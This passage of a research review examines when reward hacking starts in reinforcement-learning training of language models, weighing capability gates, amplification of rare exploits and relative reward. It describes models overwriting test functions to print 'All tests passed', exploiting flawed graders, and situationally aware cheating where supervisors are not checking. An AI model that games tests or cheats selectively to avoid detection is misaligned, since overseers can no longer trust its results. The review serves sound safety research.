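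Hide-and-seek and the experiments of Pan and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because their networks started with random parameters. The hide-and-seek policy had only 1.6 million parameters and had to learn everything from play, including how to move. A language model has already learned to write code before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have the skills for some exploits from the first step, while a new network would have to learn them during training.

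### Policies that understand how they are trained

One skill could help with many exploits, whereas the argument from difficulty treats skills as pieces of a particular exploit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses situational awareness, the ability to recognise which facts apply to oneself and one's current circumstances and to use them when choosing what to do. For a language model, these facts include that it is being trained, what its human supervisors are looking for and how they are likely to react.

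Ngo and colleagues expect training to strengthen this ability because it helps with honest work. For example, a model that has accurate information about the limits of its knowledge can give better-calibrated answers, and one that has accurate information about what people want from AI systems can follow requests better. A model can also use this information to reason about flaws in the feedback. It could then behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that no one will notice. They call this situationally aware reward hacking.

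Situational awareness can make exploits succeed more often. Suppose supervisors carefully check half of all tasks and give no reward to any exploit they find. A policy that cheats on every task succeeds half the time, while one that can tell which tasks will be checked can cheat only on the others and succeed nearly every time. Situational awareness would therefore usually act as a soft gate, since exploits can still earn some reward without it.

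Ngo and colleagues also expect crude hacks to come first and subtler ones later, because supervisors will catch and penalise the crude hacks, which favours the ones they miss. This makes onset harder to measure, because researchers who count only the hacks they can detect may see the rate fall as the policy gets better at hacking.

This part of the case was a forecast, not a result from a training run. The paper's direct evidence is about what models know. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about systems like itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights. But a model can answer such questions without using the knowledge to cheat, and it could have learned the answers from text before reinforcement learning began.

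Selective cheating may also require less understanding than the term suggests. Ngo and colleagues note that a policy only has to detect that different behaviour earns reward in different parts of training, which need not involve planning or broad goals. They cite an experiment on digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve. The organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, and they stopped the unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

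## The case that the exploit was there from the start and training amplified it

An exploit can stay rare for most of a training run even if the policy could carry it out from the first step. A language model that writes a working exploit once in a thousand rollouts already has the skill, so training only has to sample the exploit and reinforce it until it becomes common. On this view, how long that takes depends on how rare the exploit was at the start and how fast training increases its frequency.

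Suppose each update multiplied the odds of an exploit by 1.2. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts would reach half of them after 38 steps, and one that starts in 0.01% would take only 13 more steps. Early growth should be slower, because an update can reinforce an exploit only if the exploit appears in the batch. When most groups contain no success, a behaviour that is half as common gets half as many useful updates, so it takes about twice as long to double. In batches of 256, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would take about 4,000 steps on average to appear once. Larger batches shorten the wait. Amplification can therefore account for a delay of almost any length, so a long delay doesn't by itself suggest that the model lacked a skill at the start.

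### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an experiment in which the exploit needs no skill at all. The company, which hosts training runs for other developers, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with batches of 128. The score combined a visible part, for doing the task, with a hidden part:

score = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

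where w is the weight of the hidden part. The hidden reward was 1 if the response contained a chosen word and 0 if it didn't. The prompt never mentioned this reward.

In the first set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest and set no further requirements. Prime Intellect gave each of six words its own run:

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
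|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still climbing. The model could write "Tuesday" all along, although the curve alone, which stayed near zero at first and then rose steeply, could suggest that it had to learn something before it could use the exploit. The experiment therefore shows that a long delay can occur without a capability gate, but not that gates are absent elsewhere, because Prime Intellect picked an exploit that could not have one.

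Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate reduced the number of steps needed by roughly three to five. At three steps per doubling, "copper" should have taken about 25 steps and "Tuesday" about 28, but both took far longer. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase, which is plausible given the batch size. At their starting rates, "midnight" had an 87% chance of appearing in any given batch, compared with only 18% for "Tuesday".

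The starting rates are uncertain, though. Prime Intellect doesn't give the sample size, but all six rates fit a sample of 640, with 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 hits. A multiple of 640 would also fit. If the sample was 640, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. For "copper", with two hits, the range is about 0.04% to 1.1%. The three rarest words may not be in the right order, so the table is weak evidence of how the delay depends on rarity below 1%, but the broad contrast between common and rare words is more reliable.

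Besides rarity, the words differed in how much they changed the rest of the vocabulary. When the hidden word was "copper", the other words hardly changed, because a forest story can include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. When it was "Tuesday", nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model's stories had shifted from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may have come from this change of genre.

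Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor for hacks and that any behaviour with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because in practice there is a floor that depends on the size of the run. A run of 100 steps draws 12,800 rollouts, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times even at its starting rate. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

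### The same word at different speeds

In a second set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver" and the visible task was harder. One prompt asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lowercase, without commas and with each sentence starting with a different letter, among other requirements. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same but changed how the visible reward was calculated:

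| How the visible reward was calculated | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

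The model started with the same chance of writing "silver" in all five runs, yet the word took between 38 and 77 steps to take over. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the visible reward and the hidden bonus for "silver". While the visible reward can still improve, differences in it account for much of each rollout's advantage, so the bonus has less influence. When the visible reward is stuck at the bottom or the top, only the bonus distinguishes one rollout from another. In a further run, the prompt banned words containing the letter v, which rules out "silver". The ban made the visible reward harder to raise, and the model took up "silver" more readily.

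So an exploit's starting rate doesn't determine its onset, even when the exploit needs no skill. But the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. A run in a separate comparison took 64 steps instead of 58, though it seems to have had the same set-up as the average over all checks.

That comparison tested the effect of instructions. Telling the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours brought the exploit's onset forward from 64 steps to 41, and telling it that it could optimise for any scoring pattern brought it forward to 51. With a 3B model, the ban again brought the onset forward, from 66 steps to 53, but with permission to optimise for any pattern, the exploit did not take over within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even though the instruction was not to write about them. If so, the ban simply raised the exploit's starting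 rate, but the company reports no starting rates for these runs.

Once "silver" began to spread, its share of responses rose from almost zero to half in about 20 steps. Variation in the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the takeover. The update formula implies this, since a group split evenly between successes and failures produces the largest multiplier. A sudden rise is therefore normal for an exploit that the policy could always carry out, and it doesn't show that the policy has just acquired a skill.

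### Absent or only rare

Training can amplify an exploit only if the model sometimes succeeds at it before training, and no finite sample can rule this out. If the exploit succeeds with probability p per rollout, the chance of seeing no successes in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A researcher who sees no successes can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

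With 1,024 rollouts, the number Deng and colleagues drew per puzzle, the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, a run of 59,000 rollouts on similar puzzles would contain about 170 successes, enough for training to amplify. To bring the bound below one expected success per run, the researcher would need about 177,000 rollouts without a success, three times as many as the run itself contains. Pooling rollouts from many puzzles reaches that total faster, but it bounds only the average rate. The exploit may still work fairly often on a few puzzles, and training could start from those.

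Prime Intellect's table shows how easily a rare behaviour can look absent. If "Tuesday" really appeared in 1 in 640 stories, a sample of 640 had a 37% chance of not containing it. The table would then have listed 0%, and "Tuesday" would have seemed to have arisen during training.

### Estimating a rate too low to measure

In an April 2026 study, EleutherAI tried to get around this problem. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on examples of 14 of its 26 exploit types and tested the model on ten others. It measured exploit rates directly at several checkpoints, with 64 attempts per problem at the early ones. It also estimated the rates by starting the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit and letting the model continue.

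The opening words came from a donor, a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b that EleutherAI had trained on exploits. Because the model would rarely write such words itself, each success must count for less. Suppose an opening leads to an exploit 10% of the time, and the model is a thousand times less likely to write it than the donor is. That opening then adds 10% × 1/1,000, or 0.01%, to the estimate. In theory this method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average, provided that the donor can produce every opening that the model might.

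| Checkpoint | Estimated rate, all types | Measured rate, all types | Measured rate, four late types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 0.03% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 0.45% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 4% |
| 76 | Over 100% | 35% | 33% |
| 228 | Over 100% | 61% | 44% |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 60 to 100,000. Later estimates were impossibly high, because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the average. The method cannot yet establish that an exploit is too rare to turn up during a run.

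EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and found out why the early estimates had failed. The reasoning contained none of these words in three of the four successful exploits examined at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits looked accidental. The model reasoned about the task in an ordinary way and happened to write code that the flawed grader accepted, whereas the donor's openings steered it towards deliberate cheating. This supports the amplification view in one respect, since a policy can produce its first few successes without understanding or planning an exploit.

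Four exploit types did not appear before checkpoint 25. Three of them involve retrieving the expected answers while the grader is running, for example with Python's debugging tools. The fourth only requires a function that approves every answer, much like the replacement run_tests() function, so the exploits that appeared late were not always the difficult ones. The zeros also do not prove that the model lacked the skill. If EleutherAI made 64 attempts on each of the 62 tasks of these types, the zero at each earlier checkpoint comes from about 4,000 attempts and is compatible with any rate up to about 0.075%. The rate of 0.1% at checkpoint 25 corresponds to about four successes. The rate very probably rose, since the three earlier checkpoints had no successes in a total of about 12,000 attempts, but it may have been above zero before it rose.

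Two further results suggest that the skill was already at least partly present. The early estimates for the four late types were generally only a little lower than those for the other types. After a single step of fine-tuning, when the model almost never exploited a grader unaided, a five-word opening from the donor led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, and a 100-word opening led to them in 18.6%. So for some exploit types, the model could already complete an exploit but rarely started one. The longer openings may also have supplied part of the plan, which would make this result weaker evidence of skill.

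The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. By about checkpoint 14, the trend separated all six cases in which an exploit type later passed 10% from the ten in which it didn't. However, eight of those ten came from control models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits, which made the two groups easy to separate.

These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely whether or not the model would ever have produced them. It skips the search that, on the amplification view, causes the delay, and it can teach a model exploits that reinforcement learning would never reach. The order in which exploit types appeared in this study is therefore a poor guide to their order in a reinforcement learning run.

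### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all

Researchers face the same problem in a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning can add reasoning abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, which is often called sharpening. If it only sharpens, any exploit that appears during training was within the starting model's range, and amplification is the natural explanation for its late onset. If it can add abilities, a late exploit could also depend on a skill the model learned during training.

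*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the problem counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so even a problem with a small p is likely to count when k is large enough. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when given one sample, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. In one training run, the success rate with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 samples fell.

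Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full test suite by luck. The starting models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The starting model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. If the same is true of exploits, a researcher who samples the starting model about a thousand times per task should usually find the exploits that the model later learns.

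Some of this evidence has since weakened. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. At limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result did not survive a correction for multiple tests. Token limits were part of the problem, because unfinished answers were scored as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% and 2% for two models trained from it. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their starting model at large k, while two with 7 billion did not.

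The main reply to Yue and colleagues came from work on ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for many more steps on a broad mix of tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported that training kept expanding the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others. Later tests have been less favourable. In Chen Yang's experiment, ProRL's model was one of the two small models that fell behind, at some point between 12 and 63 samples.

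*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. One of them, ProRL v2, had trained for 3,000 steps but reliably solved only three problems that its starting model had answered wrongly in all eight tries. Across all 20 models, problems of this kind added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Shan Yang then gave the starting models 56 more tries at each of 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and they solved 87. This is to be expected, because eight failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 31%. After further checks, 5 of 144 such problems still counted as solved only by the trained model.

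Other work finds larger gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a starting model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. A falling total therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 tries per problem, it solved 33 problems that its starting model missed and missed only one that its starting model solved. A much smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found no gain. With 64 tries per problem, the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 20 and none of the other ten.

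The tasks may matter as much as the method. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. On 100 of these, the trained model solved five that the starting model had missed in 64 tries, and missed one that the starting model had solved. Zhai and colleagues treat this as a real expansion, but it is small. On 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the counts vary by chance.

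### What a gate requires

Even the best of these results comes from a finite sample, and a starting model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 1.2%. But a capability gate doesn't require a starting rate of exactly zero. Suppose training begins to reinforce an exploit only after practice on honest tasks raises its success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred. On the sharpening view, the model had the ability from the start, but this still counts as a strict gate under the practical definition because training didn't reinforce the exploit until the model had improved at the skill.

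*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on other tasks can raise the success rate of an exploit that the run has not yet sampled. On this account, reinforcement learning makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can chain them into something the starting model never managed. As with the chains that Huang and colleagues studied, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing a task to finishing it often without learning any new step.

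Experiments on combining skills give mixed results:

- In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, a study from 2025, models that had seen only two separate operations in pretraining scored 0% on the combination, and GRPO did not help. A modest number of combined examples in pretraining was enough for GRPO to work.
- *OMEGA* (2025) describes a model that often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning. These gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of the skills together.
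- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model on programs that simulate bouncing objects. On unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. On qualitatively new kinds of motion it stayed near zero.
- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on whole chains of operations improved accuracy by 37.8 points over supervised training alone, against 10 points for reinforcement learning on single operations.

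*RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that it succeeded because coding tasks combine by merging modules and don't need a new line of reasoning. Many coding exploits look similar in this respect, which would help skills from honest practice carry over to them. However, this transfer may be limited, because practice on single pieces helped much less than practice on whole chains, and honest puzzles seldom teach how the pieces of an exploit fit together.

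The order in which exploits appear may also depend on how the skills they need fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracks a model as it learns a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The model mastered solutions that split the work evenly between sub-tasks before long, lopsided ones. If exploits follow the same pattern, knowing which skills each one needs would not be enough to predict which comes first.

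Shan Yang also ran a small training experiment, and the results favour amplification. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the model's solve rate on them from 10% to 28% but made no difference on 293 other hard problems. Reward improved performance on a problem only after the model had solved it in at least one sample. The run lasted at most 60 updates, so it provides little evidence about slower transfer, where a gate would matter most.

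An exploit can also become more likely before it has ever succeeded, which neither account has covered so far. This can happen when other answers keep failing and the training rule, unlike GRPO, updates the model even when every rollout in a group fails. Chen and colleagues used a rule of this kind. It gives each failure a reward of −1, which makes the answers in the group less likely and leaves more probability for all others. When they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, the model solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 tries than its starting model did.

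Training doesn't always amplify a behaviour either, even one that succeeds from the start. Chen Yang found two competition problems that ProRL's starting model solved in 14 of 128 tries each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 tries and the other in none. Across the models in that study, 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve collapsed in this way, usually because the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. An exploit that works in 11% of rollouts is available for training to amplify, but it could presumably disappear just as completely if training settled on something else first.

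## The case that exploits take over when honest work stops paying

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same task, so whether an exploit spreads depends partly on how well honest attempts do. On the relative-reward view, a policy may be able to carry out an exploit for a long time while honest attempts earn enough reward to keep it rare. The exploit takes over when honest attempts earn too little by comparison, because the tasks are too hard or because the policy has stopped improving at them.

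### Two success rates

Suppose a policy tries an exploit with probability a and otherwise works honestly. Exploit attempts pass with probability s, and honest rollouts pass with probability h. If a single parameter, the log-odds of an attempt, controls the choice, the average update changes it in proportion to

a(1 − a)(s − h).

Attempts become more common if s is larger than h and less common if s is smaller. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which affects the speed of this change but not its direction.

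An exploit that succeeds half the time will therefore spread on tasks where 10% of honest rollouts pass and die out on tasks where 90% do. If an exploit always works, a higher honest pass rate can slow its spread but can't reverse it. Raising that rate from 10% to 90% reduces the gap s − h from 0.9 to 0.1, so the exploit, while rare, spreads nine times more slowly.

Late onsets are hard to explain on this view, because honest pass rates usually rise during training, which should make exploits less competitive. One possible explanation is that once every rollout on an easy task passes, its group contributes nothing to learning, so more of the learning comes from tasks where honest rollouts mostly fail. This may be why Deng and colleagues saw hacking begin earlier when they ordered the puzzles from easy to hard than under many alternatives. The hidden word in Prime Intellect's runs also spread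 fastest when the visible reward was stuck near zero.

However, exploits can spread before honest work stalls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models a grader that accepts some wrong answers. Expected reward in this model depends only on the total share of accepted responses, so that total and the exploits' portion of it can grow together. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) considers an idealised policy with two answers that earn the same reward and one that earns nothing. Whichever rewarded answer is more likely at the start takes over completely. A rare exploit should therefore not displace an honest solution that the policy already produces reliably, and should be most likely to take over on tasks where the policy has no such solution.

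### Changing what an exploit pays

Researchers can test the comparison by changing an exploit's reward while keeping its difficulty the same. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an agent in a small grid world could either solve a task with a key and a locked door or press a button that tampered with its own reward. With no penalty for pressing, the agent learned the task in only 1 of 20 runs. It learned the task in 3 runs with a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 with penalties of 0.1 and 1. Pressing the button takes no skill, so the difference must come from the change in reward. In seven of the runs with a penalty of 0.1, the agent still pressed the button at least once per episode, but it also solved the task.

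*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) changed the difficulty of the exploit instead. A language model could earn reward by using a hint that either stated the answer directly or required one to three steps to work it out. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the hint made learning slower, but all the runs ended near the same reward. The paper concludes that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to explore than the task. But the model learned the loophole at every level of difficulty, so these runs show only that a harder loophole delays hacking. Testing the rest of the claim would require a task that is easier than its loophole.

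### An exploit that fails, fades and returns

The most detailed evidence for this view is in Wu and Tang's *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (2026), previously titled *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained Microsoft's four-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Both models date from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so any hacking probably came from the new training.

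The scoring matched that of Deng and colleagues. The prompt contained the problem and the first line of the function to write, but not the tests. The policy could overwrite run_tests(), although Wu and Tang never asked it to. Each run lasted 200 steps of 256 rollouts, and both models went through the same three phases in all five runs with different random seeds:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** A large fraction of rollouts rewrote the test function from the first step. Most failed because the new function contained real checks that the policy's own solution could not pass.
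- **Steps 10 to 25.** The policy wrote fewer test functions and more ordinary solutions. Few of these were correct, because the problems were hard for such small models.
- **From about step 25.** The policy went back to rewriting the tests, but the new functions just printed a message such as "All tests passed". These succeeded and soon dominated training.

Two of the early failures had different causes. At step 5, Phi had to determine whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. Its test function asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not, which is false, because inserting a "d" turns one into the other. A correct solution would have failed that check. Llama had to recover a list of numbers from a shuffled list that also contained their doubles. Its first check was right, but its solution failed because it returned an empty list whenever it reached a number that occurred an odd number of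 times.

By the end of training, Phi exploited the loophole in 99.9% of its responses to test problems and Llama in 78.9%. Without write access, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%. Honest attempts had therefore earned very little reward. Even after 200 steps of training without the loophole, Llama would earn the full reward about once in fifteen tries, while a function that only prints a message earns it almost every time.

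### Limiting honest reward

Wu and Tang suspected that the policy returned to rewriting the tests because it earned little reward from honest solutions in the middle phase. In the first of two tests of this idea, they trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to exploiting, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it.

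Easier problems change many things besides the amount of honest reward, so the second test limited that reward directly. Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to the update at each step, trying limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made exploiting return sooner. A limit of 50 has no effect until about a fifth of the rollouts are correct, while a limit of 10 takes effect once more than 4% are.

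This is good evidence that the amount of reward available for honest solutions affects when the exploit begins. Only the reinforcement for correct solutions changes, while the training problems, the code needed for the exploit, and the reward for each successful hack stay the same.

It is less clear how the limit works. A rewrite that checks nothing passes almost every time, so by the formula above, it should spread on any problem that the policy doesn't already solve. Honest success can slow that spread but not reverse it. However, correct solutions also make failing rewrites with real checks less likely, and this probably makes the policy less likely to write any test function, including one that checks nothing. A limit on correct rollouts weakens this effect, so the policy may keep writing test functions and sooner find one that checks nothing. If so, honest reward delays the exploit mainly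 by making it harder to find. The same process could explain why Phi stayed honest on the easier problems.

### Did the honest phase teach the exploit?

During the first ten steps, a lack of capability seems to have limited the exploit. The policy had access to the exploit and was inclined to use it, since it tried often, but it rarely succeeded. Its success rate rose after it had spent some time on honest work.

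Wu and Tang suggest that solving problems honestly helped the policy exploit the tests by teaching it what kind of output passes. They didn't test this, and their experiment with limits on correct rollouts counts against it. The limits reduce how much the policy can learn from honest success. If it needed those lessons to exploit the tests, lower limits should have delayed the onset of exploitation, but they brought it forward. The policy might still have learned something useful from failed solutions or from code that merely compiled, which the limits didn't affect.

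The change in the exploit is also odd if a lack of programming skill was what kept the models from using it, since the version that worked was easier to write. At most, the models lacked the knowledge that the function didn't have to check anything.

The policy may not have needed to learn anything from honest work. Suppose that in one rollout out of a thousand, the untrained policy writes a function that checks nothing. About six such rollouts would appear in the first 25 steps, and each would earn the full reward. Training could amplify them while suppressing the more common rewrites that contain real checks. The total number of rewrites would then fall and rise again, as Wu and Tang observed.

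To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could count the two types of rewrite separately at every step. If functions that check nothing were already succeeding in the first ten steps and then steadily became more common, amplification would explain the return. If they were absent until the honest phase, the researcher could train copies of the model without write access for 0, 15 and 50 steps, then give them write access. If honest practice teaches the exploit, the copies with more practice should succeed in a larger share of their first attempts. The researcher could also ask each copy directly for a test function that its solution will pass, which measures success without waiting for the copy to try the exploit on its own.

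Wu and Tang came close to this when they gave write access to models they had trained honestly for 200 steps. Phi exploited it in 2.5% of responses and Llama in 1.9%. In a batch of 256, that would be about six successful hacks for Phi and five for Llama, which is plenty for training to amplify. But without the same measurement for the untrained models, we can't tell whether honest practice raised or lowered the rate.

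### Ten runs on easier problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the effect of problem difficulty with more runs. The paper extends their earlier forum post, *Steering RL Training*, and uses the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same exploit, replacing run_tests(). They made three training sets of 992 LeetCode problems each. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They trained the model ten times on each set, using a different random seed each time.

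All ten runs on the hard set ended up exploiting, but only six of the ten on the easy set did. In those six, exploiting took over about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set. A delay of that length would nearly double the 80 to 100 steps in the earlier post.

The relative-reward view would predict a delay of roughly this size. GRPO gives each success less weight as successes become more common. The weight falls from 2 at a pass rate of 20% to about 1 at 49%, so a rare exploit that always works should spread about half as fast on the easy set. The close match is partly luck, because each set mixes easy and hard problems and an exploit can spread faster on the hard ones.

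The difference between ten runs and six is less certain than the delay. If the two sets were equally prone to exploitation, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time. The definition of an exploiting run may also exaggerate the difference. Wong and colleagues count a run as exploiting when exploits outnumber correct responses, so the threshold is higher on a set where the model gets more answers right. At the starting pass rates, it would be about 17% of responses on the hard set and 33% on the easy one. Exploits usually spread too quickly for this to explain the 70-step delay, but it could affect whether a run that stayed near the threshold counts as exploiting.

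Wong and colleagues put responses that both overwrite the tests and solve the problem in a separate category. If these responses count as correct, a policy that overwrote the tests every time and solved 60% of the problems would not count as exploiting. That could happen on the easy set but is much less likely on the hard one.

Easier problems may also slow the learning of both honest solutions and exploits. The hard set leaves out problems that the untrained model solved in all 16 tries, while the easy set seems to include them. Such problems mostly produce groups where every rollout passes, so the policy learns little from them.

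To find out whether the remaining easy runs were just slow, Wong and colleagues continued all ten from 400 steps to 800. The hacking rates hardly changed, even though each run drew another 102,400 rollouts. If onset depended only on the number of steps, some of the honest runs should have started to exploit. The relative-reward view explains the result better, since by then the policy had probably learned to solve many of the problems and had little to gain from an exploit.

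The learning rate complicates this result. Wong and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which normally lowers the learning rate, and so shrinks the updates, almost to zero by the planned end of a run. If the extra 400 steps continued at that low rate, the policy could hardly have changed, whatever it sampled. The result would be stronger if those steps had used a learning rate high enough to start an exploit on the hard set.

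Returns to honest work were still rising, at least in the usual sense, when exploits took over. Wong and colleagues put the average solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out, up from 20% before training, although this figure may include runs with countermeasures. The rise fits the version of the view in which an exploit takes over once it earns more than honest work, but not the version in which it takes over only after the policy stops improving.

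### Finding an exploit and spreading it

Another experiment separates the search for an exploit from its spread. Wong and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward for correctness with partial credit for each test passed, so unsuccessful honest work still earned some reward. This should make an exploit less valuable by comparison. In a group with one successful exploit and 15 wrong solutions, the exploit's advantage is 3.87 under all-or-nothing rewards. If seven of the wrong solutions pass enough tests to earn two-thirds of the full reward, the advantage drops to about 1.8.

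The first 50 exploits did receive a smaller average advantage under partial credit. The policy found its first exploit at about the same time as before, but the exploit then took slightly longer to spread. The difference in onset was small and not statistically significant. Partial credit also made little difference to how much the policy exploited the tests by the end of training.

The starting attempt rate probably matters more than this. Wu and Tang used almost the same settings as Wong and colleagues, including the batch size, learning rate and scoring, yet their models took up the working exploit at about step 25. Phi and Llama rewrote the tests in a large fraction of rollouts from the start, while Qwen3-4B did so in only 0.09% of responses. Phi and Llama were also weaker programmers, so honest solutions earned them reward less often. Both differences would be expected to make the exploit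 take over earlier, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Why competence works both ways

Learning to program can raise both of the success rates in the formula. Suppose a policy rewrites the tests but includes real checks, as Phi and Llama did at first. If it programs badly, it will fail its own checks. As it improves, its solutions may pass three simple checks of its own long before they pass the full hidden suite. If honest solutions now pass 15% of the time and these rewrites pass 40% of the time, the policy's greater skill has made the exploit worthwhile. If the policy improves further and solves 95% of the problems, it gains almost nothing by rewriting the tests, and it could lose the reward through a mistake in its own checks.

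A policy may therefore benefit from an exploit only within a range of competence, when it can carry out the exploit but still needs it. The range depends on the task. During the same run, the policy can be above the range on easy problems and within it on hard ones, and training on the hard problems may then spread the exploit to the easy ones. An exploit that needs almost no skill, such as writing an empty test function, has no lower limit, and competence mainly makes it unnecessary.

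This can confuse comparisons between models, as in Wu and Tang's experiment with Phi and Llama. Phi was the better programmer, with more than twice Llama's solve rate after honest training. On the easier problems, Phi stayed honest and Llama exploited the tests. On the harder problems, both models exploited the tests, and Phi did so more often by the end. A researcher who looked only at the easier problems would conclude that skill prevents hacking, but might conclude the opposite from the harder ones alone.

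Tests of finished models support the idea that difficulty makes exploits more attractive, because each model's skill stays the same while the task gets harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard and hard versions of tasks that offered the same exploits. A successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The overall exploit rate was higher on the hard versions, and none of the 13 models had a lower rate on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes used the exploits on the hard versions but never on the standard ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested also cheated more as Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle got harder. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten games, so the individual rates are rough.

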